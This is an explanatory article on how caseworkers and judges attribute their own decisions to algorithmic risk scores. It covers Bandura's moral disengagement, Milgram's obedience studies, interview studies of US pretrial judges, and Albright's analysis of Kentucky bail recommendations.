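# Responsibility displacement onto algorithms: how professionals attribute decisions to AI systems they still control

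## What displacing responsibility onto an algorithm means

Psychologists use the term "displacement of responsibility" for treating one's own act as dictated by an authority, and so feeling or claiming less responsibility for it. The authority can be an algorithm. Suppose a caseworker in a housing office has to decide whether a family gets an emergency flat. She uses a program that turns a dozen entries about the family into a priority score. The score is high enough for a flat, which she thinks is a mistake, so she changes "current accommodation" from "temporary" to "stable" and runs the program again. The new score is too low, and she tells the family that she is sorry, but the system decided.

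The caseworker's claim that the algorithm decided is false, or at best leaves out the main part. She picked the entry, and the office's rules also allow her to set any score aside if she writes down a reason. Judges, police analysts, immigration officers, lenders and managers often work in a similar position. They have an algorithm (any fixed procedure, from a points sheet to a trained AI model, that turns information about a case into a score or a proposed action) and some power over the result, yet some of them still say that the algorithm decided. That statement alone doesn't show how much power the caseworker had, or whether she believes it, is easing her conscience, or wants to avoid a scene. Few studies record both what people said about an algorithm and what control they kept.

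### Bandura's theory

The term "displacement of responsibility" comes from Albert Bandura, who studied how people with ordinary moral standards come to violate them. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) starts from self-sanctions, the satisfaction or self-condemnation people feel about their own conduct. People adopt standards as they grow up and judge what they do against them. Self-sanctions work mostly in advance, because a person who expects to despise herself for an act tends not to do it. But they restrain people only when something activates them, and people have many ways of keeping them inactive. Bandura called this moral disengagement, and it explains how someone can be considerate in one setting and cruel in another without any change of standards.

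He described eight mechanisms. Three work on how the person sees the act, two on her own part in it, one on its effects, and two on how she sees the people it harms:

- Moral justification: presenting the act as service to a worthy end, such as world peace.
- Euphemistic labelling: giving the act a harmless name, such as "collateral damage" for civilians killed in a bombing.
- Advantageous comparison: setting the act beside something worse.
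- Displacement of responsibility: treating the act as the dictate of an authority.
- Diffusion of responsibility: spreading the act over many participants, so that none feels fully responsible.
- Disregard or distortion of consequences: avoiding knowledge of the harm, or playing it down.
- Dehumanization: regarding the victims as less than human.
- Attribution of blame: holding that the victims, or circumstances, brought the harm about.

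Bandura drew his cases from massacres, executions and arms dealing, which are far from the work of a housing office. Bjärehed and Bjärehed (2026) applied his scheme to hospital wards in *Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury*. They cautioned that a restrictive measure doesn't prove disengagement, because it may be the right one for the patient. Similarly, a housing officer who follows an algorithm's score displaces responsibility only if she also says or feels that the decision was the algorithm's.

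Bandura wrote that people who displace responsibility see their actions as dictated by an authority. Because they don't see themselves as the real agents, they have nothing to condemn themselves for. His starkest example is the Nazi prison commandants who claimed that they had simply carried out orders. He then added two qualifications that bring the idea much closer to office work. First, authorities in everyday life rarely announce that they take responsibility for harm. They hint, leave obvious questions unasked, and keep themselves in a position where nobody can accuse them later. Second, subordinates don't cast off all responsibility, because if they did, they would work only when told to. Bandura therefore separated duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions, and observed that the most reliable functionaries have a strong sense of duty but feel no accountability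 for those effects. For example, a caseworker can take care to complete every field by Friday without thinking about where the family sleeps.

In diffusion, a person is still seen as taking part in a decision but shares responsibility for it with a group. Bandura listed division of labour, group decisions and collective action as ways of producing it. He quoted a prison guard whose only job at 126 gas executions was to strap the prisoner's legs to the chair: "I never pulled the trigger. I wasn't the executioner." In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, supervisors chose the strength of the fake electric shocks that a group of problem solvers would receive for poor work. They chose stronger shocks when they set the punishment jointly than when each supervisor answered for it personally. Software leaves plenty of room for diffusion, because the vendor who wrote the formula, the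 agency that bought it, the clerk who typed the entries and the officer who signed the letter can each point to the other three.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. Bandura discusses people describing objects as agents under euphemistic labelling, citing a driver who told the police that a telephone pole had been approaching and had struck his car. "The system decided" also makes an object the agent. He places the plea that circumstances forced someone to act under attribution of blame, where "the score left me no choice" would also fit. For algorithms, it makes little sense to separate these categories, because all such statements are displacement if the speaker presents her own act as the algorithm's.

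### Milgram's experiments and what they support

Bandura based his idea of displacement largely on the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes a procedure in which an experimenter orders a volunteer to give another person electric shocks, using a generator with 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. The volunteer believes that the study is about punishment and learning, and that each wrong answer calls for a stronger shock. The victim is an actor who receives no shocks. He grunts at 75 volts, demands to be let out at 150, screams at 285 and soon afterwards falls silent.

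Psychiatrists whom Milgram asked before his obedience experiments expected about one person in a thousand to continue to the highest shock, 450 volts. In *The Perils of Obedience*, his 1973 account for general readers, Milgram reported that 25 of the 40 people in the first experiment did. One volunteer, whom he called Prozi, kept stopping to ask who would take responsibility if something happened to the man in the next room. The experimenter said he would, and Prozi continued to 450 volts.

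Milgram concluded that the obedient person "comes to view himself as the instrument for carrying out another person's wishes". Such people feel responsible to the authority and take pride in doing the job well, but don't feel responsible for what the job involves. Psychologists call this the agentic state. Milgram wrote that people who say they only did their duty are mostly giving an honest account of how it felt.

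Milgram's variations help rule out other explanations. When volunteers could choose the shock level themselves, the average was under 60 volts and 38 of 40 never went past 150, so the orders made the difference, rather than a taste for cruelty. When volunteers only read out the word test while someone else worked the switches, 37 of 40 stayed to the end, and they said responsibility belonged to the man at the switch. This second result looks more like diffusion of responsibility than displacement.

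Obedience in Milgram's experiments varied a lot. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of the conditions, with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum shock. Milgram's claim about responsibility has weaker support. After the sessions, he asked volunteers to divide 100% of the responsibility among the learner, the experimenter and themselves. The fully obedient ones gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves, according to *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025). That paper still defends the agentic state, arguing that volunteers had had time to reproach themselves before they were asked and may have felt differently in front of the generator. That may be so, but nobody has a measurement of how responsible they felt at the time.

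Newer experiments add to the doubt. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023), an experimenter told volunteers to destroy bugs, and obedience fell when the instructions stressed that the decision was the volunteer's own. Those who obeyed did so despite disapproving, and on video most of them seemed to feel obliged. This is hard to reconcile with a state that relieves people of responsibility. Milgram's work is good evidence that orders can make people do what they would not otherwise choose, but much weaker evidence that they stop feeling responsible while they do it.

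### A tool that gives no orders

In Milgram's obedience experiments, the experimenter was in the room, told participants to continue, and said he was responsible. The housing program, by contrast, only gives the caseworker a number. It cannot take responsibility for anything, and the caseworker can ignore it without offending anyone.

Milgram's results suggest that an algorithm's score should be easy to resist, because nobody is in the room giving orders. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only a third as many people obeyed to the end. Haslam and colleagues found that obedience depended on how directive the experimenter was, how far he was from the volunteer, and how indirect the relation between volunteer and victim was. The last factor makes the score harder to resist, since a caseworker who works from a file may hardly meet the family. The obedience experiments don't show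 which effect is larger.

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), the aeronautics researcher Mary Cummings proposed that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets users distance themselves from their actions. She called this related to Bandura's moral disengagement but distinct from it, because the buffer is the artifact through which people may disengage. She focused on weapons and other military systems, but one of her examples is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended it for consultation only. Cummings imagined staff saying that the computer, not they, had turned off the life support, but she offered no record of a clinician saying this.

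Cummings also observed that users of such systems have decision-making authority of their own and cannot truthfully say that they were just following orders. Unlike Milgram's volunteers, who had someone to obey, the caseworker has to treat the program as an authority before she can shift responsibility onto it.

People do seem able to see a computer as responsible for what it does. Cummings cites research on airline pilots who ask "What is it doing?" about their cockpit automation, much as they would about a colleague, and interviews with 29 computer science students that suggested that even people with a lot of computing experience hold computers partly responsible for errors. But people can blame a computer and still blame themselves just as much, so neither finding shows that anyone felt less responsible. A caseworker who says "the system" may also mean her employer, the agency that bought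 the program and expects its staff to use it. In that case she is displacing responsibility onto her superiors, as people did before there was software.

People don't always displace responsibility onto an algorithm. Experiments that restrict a worker's choices have measured some displacement, but Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński studied ethically questionable marketing decisions and found that managers felt more responsible when AI was involved, according to *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability* from the Poznań University of Economics and Business.

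### Four ways of keeping control

To show that someone displaced responsibility onto an algorithm, one has to show that they had responsibility to displace. The person must have retained control, meaning the power to change the outcome. There are four places to look for this control.

The caseworker used her control over the inputs when she chose how to describe the family's accommodation, and the algorithm calculated its result from that description. Anyone who codes an interview, rates an attitude or chooses which records to enter has some of this control, including people who would never think of what they do as falsifying anything.

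People higher up usually control the scoring rule, including the weights, the cut-offs and the step from a risk score to a recommendation. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date. A recommendation is an action the system proposes based on that score. The same score can support different recommendations, so an agency that switches "medium risk" from "release" to "detain" changes what happens to thousands of people without changing any scores.

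Control over the output is the familiar kind: the power to override, that is, to make a decision that departs from the recommendation.

Professionals can also choose when to cite the algorithm. A judge might mention its score when it supports a harsh sentence and leave it out when it doesn't. Even if she has no control over the inputs or the formula, she still decides in which cases the score counts.

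Because someone can have one of these powers without another, an override rate is a poor measure of who is in charge. An officer who never overrides the program may be deferring to it every time, or she may be adjusting the entries until its result matches her judgment. The caseworker's refusal would appear in the housing office's statistics as a decision in line with the score.

If the rule is truly binding, with entries taken straight from tax records and letters issued by software that nobody in the office can stop, then "the system decided" is a fair description of the caseworker's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: the person had some control over the outcome, could know the likely consequences, and was free to act otherwise. The caseworker does not meet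 the first and third conditions. She made no decision, so she displaces no responsibility by citing the rule. The people who adopted the rule can still displace theirs, as when the head of housing chose the cut-off but says that the system decided.

Real rules often allow an override but make it harder to use. The officer may need a supervisor's signature, or may get a bad review for overriding the system. People are also sometimes wrong about whether they have a choice. When Milgram's experimenter told a volunteer named Gretchen Brandt that she had no other choice, she replied that she was there of her own free will and refused to go on, and the session ended. Other volunteers evidently did not feel that they could refuse. If nobody has told an officer about the override, she has a formal power that she can't use, and when she says that the system decided, she is wrong but speaking in good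 faith.

### Three explanations, and how to tell them apart

Social psychologists have spent decades studying the self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for good outcomes and blame outside causes for bad ones. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) reviewed the evidence and found support for motives of self-worth, the wish to manage other people's impressions, and ordinary reasoning that happens to come out in one's favour. These causes apply fairly directly to professionals who have real control over a decision but say that the algorithm made it.

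One explanation for why people attribute their decisions to an algorithm is self-exoneration, meaning that they do it to protect their view of themselves. Bandura's theory is mainly of this type. A second is blame avoidance, meaning that they do it to avoid criticism or punishment from others. A third is sincere attribution, meaning that they believe the algorithm decided, or feel that they themselves did not. Milgram's account of his obedient volunteers is of this third type, since he thought they were reporting their state of mind truthfully.

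The explanations lead one to expect different behaviour:

| Explanation | Does the person say it in private too? | Does it vary with the audience? | What happens when someone points out the person's control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exoneration | Yes | Little | The claim weakens, and the person may look for another excuse |
| Blame avoidance | No | Yes; most where blame threatens and the excuse might work | The person drops it with that listener and may use it on the next |
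| Sincere attribution | Yes | No | A mistaken belief gives way; a feeling may outlast the correction |

These are inferences from the definitions, and the supporting research mostly concerns exams, games and group tasks. It does show that audiences matter. In one experiment described by Shepperd and colleagues, people claimed more credit for a group's success when they thought their claims would stay private than when the whole group would see them, because boasting publicly would have lost them approval. A blame avoider will likewise accept responsibility in front of people who dislike excuses. Some audiences reject the excuse that an algorithm was responsible, as Stanford's hospital found when it blamed a formula for its vaccine list. The sign of blame avoidance is therefore an account that changes to win each audience's approval.

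Pointing out the caseworker's control is a weak way to tell the three kinds of claim apart. Forsyth and Schlenker (1977), in *Attributing the causes of group performance*, noted that self-flattering explanations depend on some ambiguity and lose their influence when the facts are plain or when observers know enough to refute them. All three should therefore fade, at least in conversation, once a colleague says "but you typed that entry yourself". Her behavior the following week would be more informative, because she should stop making the claim if she had honestly misunderstood the program.

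Officials who mention the algorithm only when the news is bad may be making excuses, but an honest but lazy search for a cause would produce the same pattern. Shepperd and colleagues point out that people mostly expect their actions to turn out well, so they look for a cause when the outcome is bad, and they tend to stop at the first plausible one. For someone who has just used a scoring program, the obvious candidate is the score.

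One person can also have more than one of these motives. Bandura remarked that authorities who approve harm indirectly are shielding themselves from condemnation, and that they "also have to live with themselves". The caseworker may blame the algorithm to end her meeting with the first family and half believe the explanation by the fiftieth. Researchers can't separate these motives if they record only what officials tell the people they deal with. They also need officials' private statements, or statements the same official makes to different listeners.

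### Four neighbouring ideas

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) defines agency laundering as using a technology or process to obscure one's responsibility for an outcome, so that others cannot demand a proper account of it. Agency laundering wrongs the people who are owed that account, whereas displacement can occur entirely in a person's own thinking.

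According to Rubel and colleagues' summary, the philosopher Andreas Matthias uses "responsibility gap" to describe cases in which a learning system behaves so unpredictably that nobody has enough control to be responsible for what it does. Someone who displaces responsibility onto an algorithm does have enough control, but talks as if nobody did.

Responsibility can also be displaced from an automated system onto a person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but is blamed when it fails, as the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant were after the 1979 meltdown.

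Cummings defines automation bias as the tendency to disregard contrary information, or not to look for it, once a computer has produced an answer the user accepts as correct. This is an error of judgment about the case, and someone who makes it may still say "I decided." The caseworker in the housing office, who rejected the program's first answer and retyped an entry to get another, did not make this error.

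## Judges in four US courts and their selective use of risk scores

American judges often see a risk score when they decide whether a newly arrested defendant, whom the law presumes innocent, should wait for trial in jail or at home. At a pretrial hearing, usually within a few days of the arrest, the judge can keep the defendant in jail, release them on conditions such as a cash bond, a curfew or electronic monitoring, or release them on a promise to return, known as a recognizance bond. The judge tries to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss court and how likely they are to be arrested again.

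Judges have very little time for each case. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), court staff say that hearings took from 30 seconds to fifteen minutes, and most often five. In that time, a pretrial officer presents the risk score, the prosecutor and the public defender each summarise the evidence and ask for an outcome, and the judge talks through the case and rules.

A pretrial officer looks up the defendant's record, in many places also interviews the defendant, and enters the information into a program to produce the score. The arithmetic can be very simple. Between 2011 and 2013, Kentucky officers answered a list of questions and added points for each "yes". A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides*.

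The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool, works in two steps. Officers first enter the defendant's age and eight facts about their record and current charge, and the program returns one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A separate set of local rules then converts these into a recommendation. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021), in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, note that the tool's guidelines once allowed a recommendation to detain but later dropped it. After that change, the worst scores could lead to a different recommendation than before.

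Nearly all jurisdictions that use pretrial risk assessment tools offer the recommendations as advice and generally cannot make judges follow them, according to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges departed from the pretrial office's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, as Garrett and Monahan (2020) report in *Judging Risk*. Judges therefore control the final decision, and they choose when to mention the score. Pretrial officers mostly control the inputs to the score, and some court officers adjust those inputs to get the score they think is right.

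### Three pressures on the judge

Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban counties, labeled Northwest, Midwest, South and West in the article. These interviews averaged 52 minutes. Esthappan also interviewed 11 pretrial officers, 18 public defenders and 17 prosecutors, and spent 50 hours observing hearings in the Midwest court. The published findings draw on the judge interviews and the observations, with the other interviews as background. This is a limitation, because public defenders regularly hear what judges say about scores and have no reason to portray the judges favorably.

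Most judges welcomed the scores in some cases and dismissed them in others, though Esthappan had expected each judge to do one or the other. Esthappan attributes the variation to three pressures.

One reason judges use the scores is their caseload. They handle many defendants with little information, and some of those defendants have no lawyer. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Williams doubted her county's scores, partly because they relied on what defendants said about themselves, but she still found very high and very low ones useful. Judge Brown said that when he had run into court without preparing, he opened the file and looked first at the score. Both use the score to save time. Neither says that it made the decision, so this isn't displacement of responsibility, though they may rely on it too much.

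The law also puts pressure on judges, because it requires them both to impose the least restrictive conditions they can and to protect the public. Judges used the scores here too, but felt free to set stricter or more lenient conditions than recommended. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. His score was high because of a long criminal record, and the recommendation was maximum conditions or electronic monitoring, which she refused to impose. She also complained that the scores left out weapons, and was especially worried about extended magazines, which let a gun fire more rounds without reloading.

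Some months after that interview, Esthappan watched Garcia handle six cases in half an hour using a standard script. The seventh defendant had a low risk score and faced a felony battery charge involving an extended magazine. His public defender was arguing for release based on the score when Garcia interrupted and ordered detention. She told the court that the nature of the charge outweighed the score.

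This is one of the few moments in the study when an observer saw both what a judge said about a score and what the judge did with it. Garcia did the opposite of displacing responsibility. She could easily have followed the recommendation, but she named the score, rejected it and gave her own reason.

### Judge Hall and the victim

The third pressure is political, and this is where Esthappan finds judges using scores as a shield. Judges in the South and West counties stand for re-election. Judge Anderson spoke of people shouting on a judge's front lawn and making accusations of racism on social media, which judicial ethics prevents a judge from answering. Judge Jones's worst nightmare was releasing someone who then hurt somebody. Judges in South County had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might put them in the paper the next day.

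Judge Hall admitted to Esthappan that "sometimes we'll use [the risk score] as a justification" for doing something a victim doesn't want. If the victim wanted the defendant locked up, Hall would explain that a risk assessment guided the court, that the defendant had scored well on it, and that the statute and the score made it his job to set a bond that protected the community.

Hall's account is the study's best evidence of blame avoidance. Someone who sincerely believed that the score had determined the decision would not normally call it a justification, and someone protecting their self-image would have little reason to admit to the habit. Hall gives the victim one explanation and the researcher a franker one, as one would expect from someone managing blame.

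But Hall's explanation is a mild case of displacement. He says that the score guided him, not that it decided, and he also mentions the statute and speaks of setting the bond as his own job. He told Esthappan that he valued the scores because they kept emotion out of his decisions, so he may well believe what he tells the victim and also find it convenient. But he doesn't mention that he could have ordered detention anyway, and a victim who doesn't know this will probably think that Hall had less choice than he did.

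Esthappan also points to two stock phrases. Judges in the Midwest court opened most hearings by announcing, "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." When a score was politically awkward, judges said "despite" the score and added a few routine words about the case. Esthappan interprets the two phrases together as judges citing the scores when they help and otherwise ignoring them.

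The phrases are weaker evidence than Hall's remark. A judge who recites the same opening in most hearings isn't choosing to cite the score in a particular case, and the opening may be only courtroom ceremony. A judge who says "despite the score" is telling the court that she has departed from it, which leaves her more exposed to blame. The pattern would look much more like blame avoidance if judges mentioned the score only when they followed it.

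### Leniency or punishment

Most of Esthappan's examples run counter to the claim in the abstract that judges selectively invoked scores to legitimate punitive sanctions. Hall used a score to defend releasing someone whom a victim wanted in jail. Garcia did impose detention, but went against the score to do so. Judge Miller advised following the tool when giving a recognizance bond, the most lenient outcome available, and otherwise treating it like lane markings that a driver sometimes has to cross. Esthappan quotes no judge who describes citing a high score to defend a detention.

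The politics of bail explain why such examples would be rare. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the newspapers can name the judge. If a judge detains someone who would have gone quietly home and come back for trial, nobody ever finds out. Esthappan found no public process that holds judges to account for the second mistake. It follows that a judge needs an excuse mainly for release, and only a low score supplies one:

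| | Judge releases the defendant | Judge detains the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| **Low score** | Exposed if the defendant reoffends, but can point to the score | Little exposure; can say "despite the score" |
| **High score** | Most exposed, because the score is on record against the decision | Little exposure; the score helps but the judge hardly needs it |

Esthappan's claim about punishment may still be right, but for a different reason. The concern is the lower left cell, where a judge releases a high-scoring defendant despite the warning in the file. If something goes wrong, a reporter or an election opponent can find that warning. The score can therefore push the judge towards detention even if nobody mentions it in court. The tool would then be a cause of harsher decisions, but this would not be displacement, because the judge isn't attributing anything to the score. The fixed opening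 formula might also lend some scientific authority to all of the day's decisions, including detentions.

There is also evidence that judges don't rely much on scores to protect them from blame when they most need it. The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied a US city where judges saw a score and a release recommendation for each defendant between 2016 and 2020. Judges could override the algorithm, and most of them did no better than it did, according to the NBER paper *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Esthappan cites a further result from the same work. After a prominent event, such as the arrest of another released defendant for a violent crime, judges became more likely to be harsher than the scores suggested. If a low score were good protection, a judge who feared blame could have kept releasing low-scoring defendants and pointed to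 the score. Perhaps judges didn't think voters would accept that defense, or perhaps the news made them think defendants were more dangerous.

### Judges who say that they decide

Most judges tell researchers that the decision is theirs. DeMichele and several of the same colleagues had earlier surveyed judges, lawyers and pretrial staff in 30 jurisdictions for *What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?* (2019). Esthappan reports that 63% of the judges surveyed always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. These figures don't by themselves show deference, because a judge who would have released the defendant anyway also counts as consistent. A third of the judges named the loss of their discretion as a weakness of the tool, a complaint that would be unlikely from a judge who wanted to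 shift responsibility onto it.

DeMichele and colleagues later interviewed judges in three cities that had adopted the Public Safety Assessment early. The judges generally called it one tool among many, and one said that "judges are the definitive answer". Those who liked it most recommended it for younger colleagues and thought it usually confirmed what they had already decided. They gave concrete reasons for overriding it, such as a weapon, a known mental illness, or a frightened victim of domestic violence. One judge found it hard to accept releasing a person charged with a serious burglary, but noted that data from a million cases suggested there was no risk. That judge sounds persuaded by the evidence, or nearly so, rather than trying to avoid responsibility.

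Judges in Pennsylvania rarely used the risk assessment instrument that the state introduced for sentencing in 2020. Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 officials, 15 of them judges, for *Ghosting the Machine*. Judges called the instrument useless, worthless and a waste of time. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected what they did. One judge didn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. People who agree to an interview about risk assessment probably know more about it than most, so the typical Pennsylvania judge may have used the instrument even less.

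Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms explains little of this. Many judges wanted more data, and some were keen on other risk tools. The problem was mainly with this instrument, which calculates a score from 0 to 18. After years of public protest, the state's sentencing commission stopped showing the score to judges. Instead, they see a small box that reads "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. The first message means the judge should consider ordering a background report on the defendant. Judges had settled habits about ordering these reports, nearly half didn't find them helpful, and many didn't know where on the form the box was.

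Pennsylvania is therefore a poor test of whether judges will blame an algorithm. Hall could tell a victim that the defendant had scored well, but a Pennsylvania judge can't tell anyone that "Additional Information" required a particular sentence, especially when the same words appear for both the lowest-risk and highest-risk defendants. The judges Pruss met may have been unwilling to use the tool as an excuse, but they also had little opportunity to do so.

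Her interviews suggest one reason a judge might avoid the excuse even when it is available. One judge told her within seconds that voters had elected "a judge, not a robot". Another said that if a computer program were going to decide everything, the courts wouldn't need judges. A judge who says that the score decided may escape some blame, but also admits to being replaceable. Judges take such pride in their judgment that they could be very reluctant to admit this, which would help explain why Hall says only "guided".

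### Relief from uncertainty

Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, studied Eau Claire County in Wisconsin, which had used COMPAS since 2009. COMPAS is a 137-question risk and needs assessment that was later at issue in the Wisconsin sentencing case *State v. Loomis*. Hartmann and Wenzelburger expected the software to appeal to officials because it would reduce their uncertainty and give them something to blame, but they did not find blame avoidance.

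Six interviews with judges, lawyers and officials strongly supported the first reason. One person compared sentencing without the tool to throwing darts at a board. COMPAS had become so routine that a judge's first question about a plea agreement was whether anyone had done an assessment, and lawyers had to explain why if no one had. No one mentioned blame, the second reason. Hartmann and Wenzelburger suggest in their introduction that the chance to deflect blame seems to affect decisions, but by the end of the paper they call the evidence rather weak.

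In the best example, either the information in a risk score or fear of blame would have been enough to lead prosecutors to the same agreements. Before COMPAS, prosecutors were reluctant to offer lenient agreements to people facing a first charge of delivering marijuana, because they couldn't tell serious dealers from the rest. They became willing when a defendant had a low score. The score gave them information, which is how the person who described the change explained it, but it also gave them something to point to if the defendant sold drugs again.

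One official said that using all the available information let a decision-maker act "with a clear conscience", which is closer to self-exoneration than anything Hall said. But the official was describing how to reach a well-informed decision, and said that even then one wouldn't always get it right. People can reasonably feel better about a mistake if they took care beforehand, so the interview doesn't show that this official felt less responsible because of the software.

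### What judges will tell an interviewer

Hartmann and Wenzelburger did not ask about blame directly because they considered it too sensitive. Instead, they asked what had changed since COMPAS arrived, to see whether blame came up. They concede in a footnote that their interviewees may not have wanted to admit to avoiding blame. Most of the interviewees had also helped to decide whether and how the county would adopt such tools, so they had a stake in describing them as good evidence. There were only six interviewees and none was asked directly, so their silence is almost no evidence of whether they used COMPAS to avoid blame.

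Hall had nothing obvious to gain by telling a sociologist that he sometimes used the score as a justification, which makes his account easier to believe. But "sometimes" doesn't establish how often he does it, and one judge's account doesn't show how common the practice is among the other 26. Esthappan also didn't report watching him give a victim this justification.

Judges who insist that they make their own decisions are harder to interpret. They may be right, and legally the decisions are theirs. But a judge would also rather look independent than timid in front of a researcher. The same judge could say "I decide" in an interview and "we're guided by a risk assessment" in court without lying either time. Self-exoneration is the hardest motive to detect through interviews, because a judge who has come to half believe the excuse will report it as a belief.

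Esthappan suggests analysing courtroom transcripts. If researchers matched these with the scores, they could check whether judges mention low scores more often when a victim objects, when reporters are present or when an election is near, and whether they mention high scores at all when they detain defendants. Bail records can show whether decisions change when a recommendation appears, which economists have measured in Kentucky, but not what the judge told the people in the room. Transcripts would record Hall telling a victim that the assessment guided him, but not that he thinks of this as a justification, which emerged in an interview.

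## How bail recommendations changed judges' decisions in Kentucky

In most courts, it is hard to test whether judges decide differently when an algorithm's advice gives them some protection from blame, because the algorithm also gives them new information. Suppose a county introduces a risk score and advises judges to release everyone who scores low, and the judges then release more people. They may have learned from the scores that those people are safer than they look, or they may expect less blame if a release goes wrong because they followed the advice.

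Kentucky judges could already hear each defendant's risk level before June 2011, when the state added a recommendation based on those levels. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2025) uses this change as a natural experiment, a comparison that a policy creates without anyone planning it as research. The study covers about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when Kentucky did not change how it calculated risk.

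### A recommendation by telephone

Kentucky judges usually set bail by phone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer calls a judge and describes the person and the alleged offence, and the judge decides in a few minutes. If the judge sets money bail, a defendant who can't pay it can't hire a company to post it, because Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds. The Minneapolis Fed gives the example of Keith White, whom police arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. White couldn't pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

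Before June 2011, the officer could tell the judge whether the state's checklist rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk, though this may not have happened on every call. House Bill 463 then required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who rejected the recommendation and set money bail had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. Judges therefore kept nearly all their control over the bail decision.

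Because the same score can support different recommendations, the Kentucky legislature had to choose how much risk to accept. It wanted to reduce a growing jail and prison population, so it recommended lenient bail for scores below 14 on the 24-point checklist. About 90% of cases fell below that line, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. If the legislature had set the line at 2, it would have been advising judges to become stricter based on the same scores.

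### The blame-cost model

Albright describes two theories of how a recommendation affects a judge. In the prediction theory, it affects her decisions only by giving her information about the defendant's risk. A Kentucky judge can infer from the law's recommendation of lenient bail that the defendant is low or moderate risk, but the officer could already have told her that. Her decisions should therefore stay the same.

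In the blame theory, the recommendation changes how much a mistake harms the judge's reputation. Albright assumes that this is the only harm a judge faces, and that people blame a judge for a defendant's misconduct only if she released him without money bail. After June 2011, a judge could point out that she had followed the legislature's advice. Albright told the Minneapolis Fed that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

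A simplified version of the model needs three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the defendant misbehaves if released, *c* the cost to the judge if that happens, and *d* the cost to her of the detention that money bail is likely to cause. She grants lenient bail if

*p* × *c* < *d*

A recommendation of lenient bail reduces *c*, the blame a judge expects if a released defendant commits misconduct, by some share *s*. She now compares *p* × *c* × (1 − *s*) with *d*, where *p* is the chance of misconduct and *d* is her discomfort at demanding money. Suppose *p* is 20%, *c* is 10 and *d* is 1.5, in whatever units measure a judge's discomfort. Without a recommendation, the expected blame is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, which is more than 1.5, so she demands money. If the recommendation removes 30% of the blame, the figure falls to 1.4 and she releases the defendant without payment, even though she thinks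 he is exactly as risky as before.

The same judge would treat safer and riskier defendants as follows:

| Chance of misconduct | Expected blame without the recommendation | Expected blame with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.7 | Lenient bail either way |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 | Changes from money bail to lenient bail |
| 30% | 3.0 | 2.1 | Money bail either way |

The recommendation effectively raises the highest risk she will accept from 15% to about 21%. High-risk defendants get no recommendation, so *c* stays at 10 and nothing changes. The two theories therefore make the same prediction for high-risk cases but different predictions for all the others, so they can be tested against each other.

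### What changed in June 2011

Albright's first research design, differences-in-differences, compares defendants with the new recommendation to high-risk defendants. Anything that affected all bail decisions in mid-2011, such as a crowded jail or a notorious crime, should have changed the rate of lenient bail for both groups. For defendants with the new recommendation, the rate rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of roughly half. It showed no similar rise for high-risk defendants, so the recommendation is the likelier cause.

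This design assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. They did so before the law, but that period lasted less than three months because Kentucky had revised its checklist in March. The same law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed which defendants came before a judge. Albright therefore excluded those offences.

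The second design, differences-in-discontinuities, compares only defendants close to the line. Those with 13 points received the recommendation and those with 14 did not, although they were almost equally risky. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it. Part of that gap arose because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and because defendants just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Those differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so the remaining 6.2 are attributed to the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

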